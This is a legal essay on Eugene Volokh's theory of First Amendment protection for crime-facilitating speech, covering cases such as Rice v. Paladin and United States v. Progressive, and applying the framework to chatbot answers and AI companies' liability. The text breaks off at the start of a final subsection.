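# Volokh's "Crime-Facilitating Speech" and the restriction of dangerous AI outputs

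## What is crime-facilitating speech, and why had the courts not settled its protection?

In United States constitutional law, crime-facilitating speech is speech that gives people information useful for committing crimes. A chemistry book that explains how explosives work is an example, because a few of its readers may build bombs. Another is a conversation in which someone explains the same chemistry, which could be in the same words, to a person he knows is planning a bombing. Most people would want the First Amendment, which forbids the government from abridging the freedom of speech, to protect the book but not the conversation. It is hard to find a rule that does this and also handles the cases in between, which now include the answers AI systems give about pathogens and software flaws.

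Eugene Volokh, in *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005), tried to work out such a rule for the whole category. Volokh was then a law professor at UCLA. He defines crime-facilitating speech as

1. any communication that,
2. whether or not the speaker intends it,
3. conveys information that
4. makes it easier or safer for some of its audience to commit crimes, torts (civil wrongs, such as infringing a copyright), acts of war or suicide, or to get away with them.

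The definition is deliberately broad. Volokh lists sixteen kinds of case that fall under it, of which bomb manuals are the most obvious. In other cases, a thriller writer describes a real method of murder for realism, a computer scientist publishes the security flaws in a popular operating system, or a newspaper names a witness to a crime. The definition also covers an activist who hands out a list of people defying a boycott and a driver who flashes his headlights to warn others of a speed trap.

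Volokh groups these cases because a court's reason for deciding one of them will tend to decide the others. Suppose a judge denies protection to murder manuals because their publishers know some readers may use them to kill. The same reasoning would remove protection from academic articles on security bugs and newspaper stories that mention a website full of pirated films, since their publishers also know some readers may use the information to commit crimes. Anyone who wants to punish the manual but not the article needs a narrower rule, and Volokh proposes checking candidate rules against his list of cases, which he calls a "test suite", a phrase from software testing. He favors general protection with three exceptions, though he also offers the analysis to readers who would draw the line elsewhere.

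### Facilitation, incitement and dual use

Courts already had a test for speech that urges people to break the law. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government may punish such advocacy only as incitement, when the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and the speech is likely to produce it. Volokh thinks this test fits facilitation badly because the two kinds of speech do harm in different ways. A criminal typically needs a desire to commit the crime, the knowledge and ability to do it, and either a belief that he will probably escape or indifference to the risk. Advocacy encourages the desire, while facilitating speech supplies the knowledge and sometimes the means of escape.

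Volokh asks the reader to imagine one person who knows how to commit a crime undetected but does not want to, and another who would willingly commit it but does not know how. Persuading the reluctant one usually takes time, and meanwhile many people will tell him to obey the law. Instructing the willing one can take a single page, and no counterargument removes what he has learned. The imminence requirement, perhaps the most important part of the *Brandenburg* test, exists because an enraged crowd has no time to cool down or listen to the other side. That reason does not apply to instructions, which appeal to planners. A planner who gets them months before a bombing is at least as dangerous as one who gets them the day before.

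Most crime-facilitating speech is dual-use, which weighs against protecting it less than advocacy. Volokh adapts the term from arms control, where it describes products with both military and civilian uses. When a paper describes a security flaw, some readers will exploit the flaw and others will repair it. Voters may need to know how criminals get around a law before they can judge whether the law works. The publisher usually cannot tell harmful readers from legitimate ones, so a ban keeps the information from both.

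Volokh contrasts this with speech that is single-use in practice, either because the content has almost no lawful use or because the speaker knows that the particular listener means to commit a crime. The distinction matters for the common moral intuition that it is wrong to do something knowing it will help a criminal. The intuition is sound when someone coaches a known bomber, since he can refuse to help the bomber without refusing everyone else. It fails for a bookseller who knows only that somebody among thousands of customers will probably misuse a chemistry text, since he could keep the book from that person only by withholding it from all of them.

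### *Hit Man* and the hydrogen bomb

The best-known case about published instructions concerns *Hit Man: A Technical Manual for Independent Contractors*, which Paladin Enterprises published in 1983. Ten years later James Perry, who owned a copy, murdered a woman, her eight-year-old son and the boy's nurse. The boy's father, who wanted the $2 million injury settlement held in trust for his son, had hired Perry. Relatives of the victims sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the killings.

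Paladin then stipulated that it had meant to attract and assist criminals, that it had intended and known that they would use the book to carry out murder for hire, and that it had in fact assisted Perry, but it still argued that the First Amendment barred the suit. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.*, Judge Luttig (1997) wrote for a unanimous panel of the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit that it did not. He reasoned that courts had long punished people who aid crimes with words, and that *Brandenburg* protects abstract advocacy rather than step-by-step help. But he also allowed that the First Amendment might sometimes forbid liability when a publisher merely knew, or could foresee, that someone would misuse the information. Because few publishers will concede what Paladin did, *Rice* settles much less about other publishers' liability than its facts suggest.

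Volokh also doubts Luttig's view that the book had no real use except to help murderers. The trial court, which had ruled for the publisher in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, put sales at about 13,000 copies and observed that one person had used the information in ten years. Volokh points out that this counts only people who were caught, and he notes a later suit over an attempted murder. Even so, the country had only about 20,000 homicides of every kind in 1983, and very few can have been contract killings. Most buyers were probably curious or enjoyed imagining themselves as mercenaries. That use is lawful, even if one thinks little of it, and judging by these figures it was overwhelmingly the usual one. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, so no higher court resolved the disagreement. According to IBPA's *First Amendment Takes a Hit in Paladin Press Case*, the publisher's insurer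 then chose not to risk a jury trial, and Paladin withdrew the book.

The other leading case is about stopping publication in advance. In March 1979 the federal government asked a court in Wisconsin to block a magazine article by Howard Morland on how the hydrogen bomb works. Such an order is a prior restraint, which stops speech before a court has found it unprotected, and judges presume it unconstitutional. Judge Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, granted it anyway. He found that the article contained concepts missing from the public literature, and that these could help a medium-sized nation develop a hydrogen bomb faster. He did not think it was a do-it-yourself guide, because the job takes heavy industry and a team of scientists. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote. He based his decision on the "disparity of risk". Wrongly refusing the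 injunction could open the way to thermonuclear annihilation, which he weighed more heavily than the serious infringement of press freedom that a mistaken injunction would cause.

Volokh is not convinced that the article endangered national security much. The countries with the industry to build a hydrogen bomb probably also had scientists who could work out the design. Warren's partial answer was that time matters even if proliferation is inevitable, but he was relying on conflicting affidavits and acknowledged that wise people held opposite opinions. No appeals court ever reviewed his reasoning. Other newspapers published the secret, the government dropped its case, and the magazine ran the article in November 1979, as Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc.* recounts. In an aside that remains relevant, the opinion notes a warning from the Federation of American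 Scientists that recombinant DNA might someday reveal means of destruction unfit to publish, while also raising policy questions that badly needed public debate.

### A statute in two parts, and a split among the courts

Congress set its own rule in August 1999. Under 18 U.S.C. § 842(p), it can be a crime to teach people to make or use explosives, destructive devices or weapons of mass destruction, or to distribute information about how to do so. Paragraph (2)(A) applies when the speaker intends that someone use the information for a federal crime of violence, even if the speaker addresses the general public. Paragraph (2)(B) applies when the speaker gives the information to a person, knowing that this person intends to use it for such a crime. The coach of the known bomber falls under (2)(B), while the author of the chemistry book, absent a criminal purpose, falls under neither paragraph.

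The bill took three Congresses to pass, partly because of First Amendment worries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003). In *Attorney General Nominee Eric Holder, the First Amendment, and Crime-Facilitating Speech*, a post on his blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh concludes that (2)(B) is constitutional and (2)(A) is not, because he distrusts tests that depend on a publisher's purpose. He grants that the other side has plausible arguments.

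The lower courts gave Congress little guidance because their rulings conflicted. By 2005, several federal appeals courts had denied protection to speech that intentionally facilitates tax evasion, illegal immigration, drugmaking or contract killing. Three federal appeals decisions had gone further and denied protection when the speaker merely knew the speech would facilitate crime, in cases about bomb-making, illegal bookmaking and the circumvention of copy protection. Three more appellate decisions held that newspapers had no First Amendment right to name a witness when that might expose the witness to attack, even though nobody had shown that the papers wished the witness harm. But two decisions applied *Brandenburg* and protected even intentional help with tax evasion and gang activity, as long as the speaker was not inciting imminent crime. Both came from the Ninth Circuit, which had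 also issued several of the contrary rulings.

Judges who denied protection often treated the matter as ordinary aiding and abetting, under a law that applies to everyone and incidentally covers some speech. Volokh replies that aiding and abetting law does not, in practice, reach people who sell dual-use goods to strangers. Courts have generally held a seller of metal-cutting equipment liable only when he knew that a particular buyer planned a break-in, and some have declined to do so even then. Applying the doctrine to a publisher with thousands of unknown readers would extend it considerably.

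The Supreme Court's hints conflicted. In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), it took only a few sentences to treat a former CIA agent's exposure of intelligence personnel as unprotected. The next year, in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware*, it protected activists who published the names of people ignoring a boycott, although some of those people had already been assaulted. In 2002, the Court declined to hear the Ninth Circuit's gang case. Justice Stevens, writing alone, noted that the Court's cases had "not yet considered whether, and if so to what extent," the First Amendment protects instruction in crime.

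### Why strict scrutiny gives no answer

The Court's general test, strict scrutiny, does not settle whether crime-facilitating speech is protected. The test lets the government restrict speech because of its content if the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Preventing murder is plainly a compelling interest, so the outcome depends on what "narrowly tailored" means, and Volokh shows that the Court has used the phrase in two incompatible senses.

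On the demanding reading, a law must restrict the harmful uses and leave the lawful ones largely alone. The Court has struck down bans on selling adults sexual material unsuitable for children, even though some of it will reach children. An older decision followed the same logic and let cities punish littering but not leafleting, although some recipients were certain to drop their leaflets in the street.

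On the lenient reading, a law may restrict lawful speech as long as it restricts no more than prevention requires. In *Burson v. Freeman* (1992), a plurality upheld a ban on all electioneering within a hundred feet of a polling place, even though most of the speech it stopped would have intimidated nobody. A narrower rule would not have worked, because police officers generally had to stay away from the polls and could not distinguish honest campaigners from people trying to intimidate voters.

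A ban on publishing bomb instructions fails the demanding reading because it cuts off every lawful reader. It may well pass the forgiving reading, because nobody can keep a published text from criminals while leaving it available to everyone else. A judge must therefore first decide whether protecting lawful uses or preventing crime matters more, and can then choose precedents that support that decision. Volokh adds that the Court sometimes strikes down content-based restrictions without applying strict scrutiny.

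### The Supreme Court after 2005

The largest doctrinal change since Volokh wrote has been the Supreme Court's revival of the exception for speech integral to criminal conduct. In *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949), the Court upheld an order against picketers who were pressing a company into an illegal restraint of trade, reasoning that the First Amendment does not protect speech that is an integral part of a crime. Luttig relied on *Giboney* in *Rice*, but the Supreme Court did not cite it between 1991 and 2005. The Court then began citing the case regularly, as Volokh recounts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 'speech integral to criminal conduct' exception*, and lower courts used the exception to justify restrictions on speech that tells people how to commit crimes.

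Volokh reads the *Giboney* exception modestly. Speech that tends to cause a separate crime may be restricted, but courts must still define the restriction narrowly enough to spare speech that informs people who will break no law. Speech also can't count as "integral" to a crime merely because it violates the law being challenged. Otherwise, any censorship statute would justify itself. On this view, *Giboney* does little to settle the question about chemistry books.

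*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) brought the Court close to that question. A human rights group wanted to work with two organizations, one Kurdish and one Tamil, that the Secretary of State had designated as terrorist. By six votes to three, as SCOTUSblog's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* reports, the Court held that Congress may forbid even nonviolent support to such organizations, including legal advice. Volokh takes the decision to mean that strict scrutiny applies whenever a general law punishes speech for the harm its content may cause. If so, the government passed that test even though it was stopping speech with peaceful uses, and the Court seems to have applied the forgiving reading.

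There are three reasons not to extend the ruling to books. The speakers knew exactly whom they wanted to help. The statute, as quoted in the Justice Department's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* brief, defines "training" as teaching a specific skill "as opposed to general knowledge". The majority also declined to consider whether *Giboney* left such speech wholly unprotected, because the government had raised the point only in passing (footnote reprinted in Gurulé, 2010, *U.S. Supreme Court*).

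*United States v. Hansen* (2023) concerned a federal law against encouraging or inducing illegal immigration. Read literally, the law might have covered a grandmother's advice or a pamphlet. The Court upheld it, seven to two, by reading it to forbid only what SCOTUSblog's *United States v. Hansen* calls "the purposeful solicitation and facilitation of specific acts" that the speaker knows to be illegal. The majority said that if the law reaches any speech, it reaches only speech integral to illegal conduct. The decision establishes more firmly that the government may punish speech that facilitates crime, at least when the speaker has a criminal purpose and a particular act in mind, but publishers of general instructions often have neither.

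An essay excerpted on The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) criticizes the revived exception because the same words may get strong protection if a prosecutor charges incitement but much less if he charges solicitation or conspiracy. It argues that free speech should not depend on the choice of charge. Facilitation raises the same concern, since "integral to a crime" can describe a tip to an accomplice and, if read broadly, a library book. When the Court decided *Hansen* in June 2023, it had never ruled on whether the government may punish someone for publishing instructions to strangers, knowing but not intending that one of the strangers will use the instructions to commit a crime.

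## When does Volokh think such speech may be restricted?

Volokh would have the First Amendment protect crime-facilitating speech in general. The government could restrict such speech only if it substantially facilitates crime and also falls within one of three exceptions:

1. The known-listener exception covers speech to a handful of listeners, when the speaker knows they will probably use it in a crime or to escape punishment.
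2. The no-lawful-use exception covers speech that has virtually no noncriminal uses, even when the speaker publishes it to everyone.
3. The extraordinary-harm exception covers speech that facilitates harms on the scale of a nuclear or biological attack.

He is "quite confident" of the known-listener exception and tentative about the other two.

The word "substantially" excludes information that criminals already have or could easily work out, such as the fact that cyanide is poisonous. Banning such remarks would prevent almost no crime, yet the ban would reach novels, news reports and ordinary conversation. Information helps a criminal more when it is detailed and nonobvious, or when he can get it from only one source. Volokh concedes that the line is vague. He also leaves open how much the information's availability elsewhere should matter, though he notes that under North Dakota's criminal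 facilitation law, whether help was substantial depends partly on whether it was readily and lawfully available elsewhere.

### A few listeners known to be criminals

Volokh imagines a retired burglar whose friend asks him how to open a particular safe. The burglar tells his friend to give up the idea because it is too dangerous, and he wants no share of the proceeds, but he explains the method out of friendship. He does not want the burglary to happen, and may even dread it, since the police could press one of the thieves into naming him. He therefore lacks purpose, which in criminal law means aiming at a result. But he knows what his friend will do with the answer, and it helps just as much as if he wanted the burglary to succeed. Volokh concludes that knowledge should be enough here.

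For Volokh, it is enough that the speaker knows the advice will probably help a crime, because the conversation informs no voters or scientists and punishing it suppresses almost no lawful speech. He thinks the advice is too unlikely to do good, such as by showing a thief how hard the job is and scaring him off, for that benefit to count. The advice may also express loyalty, but Volokh argues that self-expression no longer justifies it once the speaker knows it will probably do nothing except help a crime. He would apply the exception even to minor offenses, and leave it to legislators and prosecutors to spare someone who helps a friend download music illegally.

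The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit took the same view of knowledge in December 2025, when it upheld 18 U.S.C. § 842(p)(2)(B), which bans teaching bomb-making to someone the teacher knows plans a violent crime. Christopher Arthur sold manuals and training in armed resistance to the government. An FBI informant told Arthur that federal agents would probably return to the informant's house and that he wanted to be ready. Arthur spent three hours teaching him to fortify the house, partly with explosives. He received 20 years in prison for the teaching and 25 in all. On appeal, Arthur argued that the statute punished too much protected speech, but he did not claim that the First Amendment protected what he had told the informant. Agee (2025), in *United States of America v. Christopher Clark Arthur*, rejected the argument for a two-judge majority. He compared the lesson to handing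 over explosives and called the gap between knowledge and purpose "a distinction without a difference" under the First Amendment.

Judge Gregory dissented because the statute does not require purpose. In the excerpts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fourth Circuit (2-1) Upholds Ban on Teaching Any Person How to Make* (2025), he points out that juries may infer knowledge from deliberate ignorance. A professor who lectures on combustion after receiving a menacing letter from someone planning to attend might then be prosecuted. Careful speakers will keep quiet because they can be sure only of their own intentions, not their listeners'. Volokh's exception would not allow the professor's prosecution, since it covers only speech to a few people. But a tutor with one worrying pupil would still have to guess how much suspicion a jury will treat as knowledge. Arthur's lawyer said he would ask the full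 court to rehear the case, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Upholds 25-Year Sentence For Bomb Instruction*.

### Facts with no lawful use

Other people's passwords and social security numbers are useful almost only to criminals. They add nothing to political or scientific debate, and nobody reads them for entertainment. Volokh considers one honest reason to publish them, which is to prove that a security hole exists. Someone might obtain social security numbers through the hole and send them to a newspaper, which prints them as proof. But the newspaper could prove the same thing with less harm by printing only the first few digits beside each name.

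A ban on publishing such facts also has some chance of working. Few people know a given password at first, and it may stay secret if the law deters them from publishing it, whereas nobody can take back general knowledge about encryption or drugmaking. The law already treats some products similarly. Several states that allow guns prohibit silencers, apparently because legislators see almost no lawful civilian use for them.

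Volokh himself raises a slippery-slope objection to this exception. Once courts may deny protection to speech with "very few" lawful uses, they may gradually stretch that phrase, and each new exception makes the next easier to defend by analogy. He thinks this risk is small enough to accept, but his reading of earlier cases gives reason for more worry, because he believes courts have repeatedly overlooked the lawful uses of technical information. In *DVD Copy Control Ass'n v. Bunner* (2003), for example, the California Supreme Court thought that a program for decrypting DVDs added nothing to public debate. Volokh replies that Congress had based copyright policy on the assumption that copy protection works, so evidence of how easily it fails bears directly on whether the policy is sound. He makes similar criticisms of the rulings on *Hit Man* and the hydrogen bomb article.

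### Harm on an extraordinary scale

Volokh argues that the seriousness of ordinary crimes should not decide whether speech is protected. The United States then had more than 17,000 homicides a year, and he accepts the risk of "a few extra lives lost" to protect dual-use speech under the First Amendment. He also doubts that courts could limit restrictions to speech that facilitates serious crimes. If they set the threshold at felonies, a newspaper could lose protection for printing the address of a website full of pirated films, since copyright infringement can be a felony. If they set it at violent crimes, chemistry textbooks and novels about poisoning could lose protection. He expects that judges who tried to set a higher threshold would end up deferring to legislatures that wanted a lower one.

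Some listeners resisted this way of reasoning when Volokh presented the project at Harvard in 2003. Terry Fisher, a law professor there, objected that Volokh was weighing net effects on social welfare when the subject was rights. Volokh answered that people recognize rights because they think having them is better, and that free speech is justified by its consequences, except in the case of self-expression. But he agreed that judges are bad at weighing harms and benefits case by case, so he wanted fixed categories.

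The extraordinary-harm exception covers harms of at least tens of thousands of deaths in a single incident. Courts developed free speech rules with ordinary dangers in mind, and Volokh does not think those rules can settle what to do about dangers orders of magnitude greater. A standard cost-benefit test would multiply the size of the harm by its probability, but he would not ask judges to estimate the probability, because it is too hard to predict whether anyone will use a given publication in an attack. He would tentatively let the government restrict explanations of how to build nuclear or biological weapons even without such an estimate. The requirement that the speech provide substantial help is therefore important, because without it the government could suppress a nearly useless account of a terrible weapon.

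His main example of the difficulty is a 2001 scientific paper that described how to make a vaccine-resistant mousepox virus. Christopher Chyba and Alex Greninger, whose article on bioterrorism he cites, warned that the same technology might produce a vaccine-resistant smallpox virus. The paper advanced science. It also alerted governments to a threat they needed to confront, since terrorists or a hostile state might have done the work without it, but it made that threat worse.

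Volokh concedes that restricting such work would have drawbacks. Only researchers with government permission could work in the restricted fields, and they could share results only with others who had clearance. Outsiders would find it harder to argue about whether certain laboratory devices should be legal or whether civil defense plans are adequate. The restrictions might even backfire if secrecy slowed the development of vaccines and detectors more than it slowed attackers. Some cases would be contested, such as discussions of security gaps at nuclear power plants. Citizens would also have to trust the government more than free speech law normally requires.

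He accepts these drawbacks partly because he expects judges to allow such restrictions anyway, as Judge Warren did with the hydrogen bomb article. The reason they give then affects what else can be restricted. If judges base the decision on the number of deaths at stake, the precedent will apply to little else. If they decide that instructions are conduct rather than speech, or that science deserves less protection than politics, they will have justified bans on much less dangerous material. The law professor Steven Gey largely agreed with Volokh, but in a footnote that Volokh quotes on his blog, he observed that how much speech the rule protects would depend on how narrowly courts read the exceptions for extraordinary harm and for speech without lawful uses. Volokh took this as a fair description of a problem he had already admitted.

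### Why knowledge and purpose make poor tests for publishers

Volokh rejects a simpler rule that would remove protection whenever a speaker knows that some reader will use the information to commit a crime, because almost every publisher in his test cases knows this, or will know it once someone such as a copyright owner complains. The law often distinguishes between knowing that a particular person will do something illegal and knowing that someone in a large group will. A shopkeeper breaks the law by selling beer to a customer he knows is a minor, but a brewer may ship beer to a college town even though he knows some minors will drink it.

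The rule would also weaken public argument, which often depends on detail. Suppose a critic thinks requiring ballistic "fingerprints" of guns is pointless because owners can easily alter them. If the law forbids him to explain how, he can only ask readers to trust him. If he can publish the method, experts can check it, and readers who don't understand the details can rely on the experts.

Many judges and scholars would instead ask whether the speaker had the purpose of helping criminals. Volokh tests this idea by listing five motives a speaker might have:

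1. He wants strangers to commit the crime, usually for ideological reasons, as when a saboteur publishes a manual for other saboteurs.
2. He wants to serve lawful readers, for instance by showing how easily people grow marijuana in order to argue that the drug laws are futile.
3. He wants to make money and would prefer that nobody act on what he sells. Volokh thinks this was probably the real position of *Hit Man*'s publisher, despite what it stipulated in court.
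4. He wants to defy censorship, like people who repost a banned document because someone banned it.
5. He wants to help a particular criminal without wanting the crime, like the retired burglar.

Only the saboteur has the purpose of facilitating crime. The others may have unworthy motives, but a court that punished them for having that purpose would really be punishing them for knowing that their speech facilitates crime.

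Even the saboteur is hard to identify, because the best evidence of a person's purpose is often their politics. If a reporter explains how people grow marijuana, a jury may reasonably consider whether he has campaigned for medical marijuana. But if the jury infers the wrong purpose, it convicts him for his opinions. Volokh suspects that something like this happened to Eugene Debs, the socialist leader convicted over an antiwar speech during the First World War. The risk would also silence people who never face trial. For example, a biochemist who writes about how drugs are made would hesitate to publicly support legalizing them.

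Purpose also changes neither the harm nor the value of what someone publishes. Volokh imagines two reporters who reveal the same secret subpoena for library records. One regrets that the story may help a suspect, while the other secretly hopes it will. Readers and the suspect learn the same thing from both. The second reporter is more blameworthy, but Volokh thinks factfinders will confuse the two too often for the difference to be worth enforcing. Volokh (2019) later extended the argument to First Amendment law generally, concluding that purpose tests are on balance unsound.

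The Justice Department relied on the speaker's purpose in 1997, when it advised Congress on restricting bomb-making information, and so did the Fourth Circuit in its *Hit Man* ruling. Judge Luttig thought this test would protect the press, because evidence that a publisher intended to assist crime would almost never exist, and news reporting could never lead to liability because its purpose is plainly to inform. Volokh calls this mistaken, since a journalist's record of opposing the law in question would supply the evidence. He also notes that the department, discussing the similar question of recklessness, acknowledged that jurors hostile to a message might be tempted to find liability.

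Scholars also disagree about whether a speaker's intent should matter in principle. Kendrick (2014), in *Free Speech and Guilty Minds*, starts from the strong intuition that it is wrong to hold people liable for harmful speech regardless of their state of mind. She argues that an interest in the speaker's intent best explains this intuition, and she grounds that interest in autonomy. Alexander (2016) replied by defending the view she attacks, that intent is irrelevant to whether speech is protected. Kendrick's argument concerns what a speaker deserves, and it does not resolve Volokh's practical worry that juries will misread intent. Her earlier paper, *A Test for Criminally Instructional Speech*, bases its test for instructions in crime on the law of aiding and abetting, which she thinks fits such speech better than the incitement test does.

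### Other lines he declines to draw

Volokh would not protect political speech more than scientific speech, because policy often depends on technical facts. Legislators cannot sensibly regulate the ingredients of explosives without knowing which chemicals matter and how hard they are to replace. The Supreme Court has repeatedly described the two kinds of speech as equally valuable, though it had never directly decided a case about suppressing science. Ashutosh Bhagwat disagrees in a paper on specific facts and the First Amendment, which the legal review site Jotwell discusses. He would give a worthless political tract more protection than a paper that might transform the treatment of genetic disorders.

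Volokh also would not require that the crime be imminent, since someone planning a crime can use instructions months later. He came to see some merit in two further restrictions, one on criminal details that serve only to entertain and one on works marketed to criminals. But he decided that neither would prevent enough crime to justify the errors it would cause.

He would also apply the same rules to lawsuits as to prosecutions. A court that finds speech unprotected can order the speaker to stop and jail him if he refuses, and damages alone can cost a person his home. Liability would deter too much good speech, because most of the benefit of useful information goes to people other than the publisher. Economists sometimes defend damages as a fair price for risky activities, but their argument fits someone whose blasting on his own land does more good than harm, and who can pay for the harm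 out of his profits. A publisher cannot do this. Liability would also fail to deter people with nothing to lose. After *Hit Man*'s publisher settled and withdrew the book, people who weren't worried about being sued posted it online for free.

### Mirror sites and compulsory filtering

Volokh argues that a ban on *Hit Man* in 1990 would have made its contents substantially harder to find. By 2005, the first result of a search for "hit man" led him to the text, and another search found seven more copies. Many seemed to be mirror sites set up to protest the book's suppression. Their operators probably knew that a criminal might read the book but did not want one to. A law that covered only people whose purpose was to help criminals would therefore not apply to them. A law that required only knowledge that criminals might use the information would cover many textbooks and newspapers, and would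 still miss mirrors abroad. Making libel slightly harder to find can do some good because fewer people then see it, but it does little to stop someone planning a murder, who will search a bit longer. Volokh concludes that the internet has reduced the benefit of banning crime-facilitating speech, though not eliminated it, and so has made the harms of a ban harder to justify.

He then describes what an effective ban might require. Congress would order internet service providers and search engines to block every site on a government list and to scan all other sites for telltale phrases from prohibited works. Prosecutors would need a quick way to add sites and phrases. Providers would also have to block foreign relay sites that let users evade the system. This would restore much of the control the government had in 1990, but it would require far more intrusive regulation than the country had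 in 2005. Volokh doubts that Congress would pass it. The system might also be an unconstitutional prior restraint, because providers would block material before any court had finally ruled it unprotected.

### Four cases

Suppose someone posts a recipe for a conventional bomb on a public website. He does not know who will read it, and his readers will include people who are merely curious or who want to know whether the law controls the right chemicals. The bomb could kill many people but not tens of thousands. No exception applies, so Volokh would protect the author, even one who hopes that somebody will use the recipe. The recipe may not even meet the threshold of substantial help, because the Department of Justice found in 1997 that anyone interested could easily obtain detailed instructions, including from legitimate reference books.

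If the author recites the same recipe to a man who has told him about a planned bombing, his speech is unprotected under the known-listener exception, even if the author does not want the bombing to happen. Volokh treats this as a clear case and does not ask whether the bomber could have found the recipe online.

Under Volokh's test, a researcher who publishes details of a flaw in a popular operating system is protected, even if she knows that some readers will exploit it. Other readers will repair the flaw, press the manufacturer to act or argue for regulation, and she often cannot prove that it exists without describing it fully. She would lose that protection if she explained the flaw privately to someone she knew was planning a break-in, or if she published working passwords. In *Recommended Reading*, a post on Princeton CITP's technology blog, the reviewer welcomed the protection for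 publishing such research. Many security researchers considered the applied part of their field legally risky, and he thought Volokh's rules would make legitimate publication safer. Volokh applies his analysis to descriptions in ordinary language, but takes no position on whether restricting source code, which a computer can run once it is compiled, counts as restricting what the code communicates.

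The extraordinary-harm exception covers instructions for making smallpox. The government could ban publishing them even if the author was a well-meaning scientist and most readers wanted to develop vaccines, and it would not have to show that an attack was likely. It would still have to show that the text gave substantial help. This would be easy to show for a complete set of instructions but much harder for a paper like the one on mousepox, which concerned a different virus and gave defenders a useful warning.

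## Is a chatbot's answer protected speech, and who knows how it will be used?

Volokh's test matters only if the First Amendment covers a chatbot's answers. If it does not, a legislature could forbid answers about explosives much as it forbids unsafe ladders, and courts would not need to find an exception. If it does, the known-listener exception is the obvious one to try, because a chatbot answers one person at a time. But that exception depends on what the speaker knows about the listener, and it is hard to say who the speaker is when a chatbot answers.

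### Whose speech is it?

Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, lean toward treating a chatbot's answers as protected speech. They accept that a program has no constitutional rights, so they look to the rights of people instead.

A chatbot's answer might be protected as its developer's speech. The company chooses the texts a model learns from and uses human ratings to adjust what it produces, much as a publisher shapes a newspaper by hiring reporters. Volokh and his coauthors call this a hard question. Nobody at the company wrote a given answer or has necessarily seen it, and many business decisions influence what a company publishes without being speech themselves. But some developers carefully craft a model to reflect their own views. Volokh and his coauthors think courts may not need to decide the question.

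They put more weight on users' right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected foreign government propaganda based on the rights of its American recipients, not those of the sender. Readers likewise have a protected interest in reading Aristotle, although courts have held that the dead have no constitutional rights. A state law against AI output that criticizes the government would keep voters from arguments they might find persuasive, whether or not a human wrote them.

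Users also speak with the help of AI, by editing and publishing what it drafts or by using it for research. Several federal appeals courts have held that people may film the police in public, because they can use the footage in later speech. Volokh and colleagues would treat a language model, like a camera, as a tool for creating speech.

Peter Salib, a law professor, argues that no one with rights is communicating when a chatbot answers. In a passage quoted in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* (Volokh, 2024), he says developers are not trying to convey a message of their own, since they want a system that can say "essentially everything". He also thinks the answer is no more the user's speech than another person's reply would be. Salib would still allow some protection, because people use the answers to inform themselves and to speak, but he would have courts apply the less demanding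 scrutiny they give to activities that merely facilitate speech.

In *Intentionally Unintentional* (2025), David Atkinson, Jena Hwang and Jacob Morrison go further, arguing that a model's output is not speech because speech requires an intention to communicate and a model has none. If so, users have no right to receive it, because a right to receive speech covers only speech.

The main question is whether listeners have a right to receive words that nobody meant to say to them, and the precedents do not settle it. The foreign propagandist and Aristotle may both have lacked First Amendment rights, but each meant something by his words. Those examples show that the speaker need not have rights, but they do not show that speech can be protected without a speaker. Volokh and his coauthors are more convincing about consequences, because a state that could freely ban chatbots from criticizing its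 governor would control a source many voters now consult. Salib's middle position might prevent that, but it would also give the government more room to restrict dual-use information than Volokh's general rule does.

Four Supreme Court justices raised related doubts in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media companies moderate posts. Justice Barrett asked whether a human being makes an expressive choice when a platform lets a language model decide what is hateful. Justice Alito, joined by Justices Thomas and Gorsuch, asked whether decisions that a model's programmers do not understand are as expressive as human ones. Neither was the majority opinion, and both discussed removing posts rather than composing answers.

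### *Garcia* leaves the question open

The first court to face the question put off answering it. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her teenage son, which she blamed on a chatbot modeled on a *Game of Thrones* character. The developer replied that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's output. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, agreed that the company could assert its users' rights but held that it still had to show that the output was speech. The company had compared the chatbot to video games and social media without explaining how they were alike. Conway cited Barrett's question about language models and said she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech at that stage of the case.

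She also let the mother pursue product liability claims about the app's design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not about the ideas it expressed. Plaintiffs in later cases have also pleaded design defects, which lets them argue that they are challenging a product rather than its words.

FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by a free speech group, calls Conway's First Amendment analysis "cursory". She looked for a human's expressive choice behind the output but did not explain why one is needed if the right belongs to the listener. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that courts can acknowledge the tragedy without giving up free speech principles. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the order.

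In AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, law professor Clay Calvert predicts that First Amendment protection would defeat most tort claims against chatbot companies unless plaintiffs could satisfy the incitement test. Volokh expects it to defeat fewer, because he thinks the existing exceptions would apply to AI output as they do to human speech. He also doubts that companies could use Section 230, the federal statute that shields websites from liability for what other people post, because a chatbot composes its own answers. He calls whether the First Amendment protects crime-facilitating speech "a difficult and unresolved question" for both AI companies and ordinary publishers.

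### One listener, millions of customers

Suppose courts do protect chatbot answers. The conversation resembles the retired burglar's advice to his friend, because one person asks and nobody else hears the reply. But the company serves millions of strangers and its staff never see most of the questions, so it also resembles a publisher.

Volokh's reasons for treating the burglar and the publisher differently support opposite conclusions about AI companies. Unlike a bookseller, an AI company can refuse one user and answer the rest, so one reason for protecting publishers applies to it less strongly. But the burglar knew what his friend was planning, and usually no employee of an AI company knows what a user is planning.

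How much this matters depends on the mental state the law requires. Volokh thinks that if courts let the government punish publishers for knowingly distributing crime-facilitating speech, which he considers possible, they might hold AI companies liable on similar terms. He thinks liability for mere negligence is unlikely. If the law required purpose, the company would be liable only if the responsible employees were deliberately trying to promote crime. A knowledge standard is therefore most likely to matter, and it raises the question of what the company must know.

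### Knowing that some users will commit crimes

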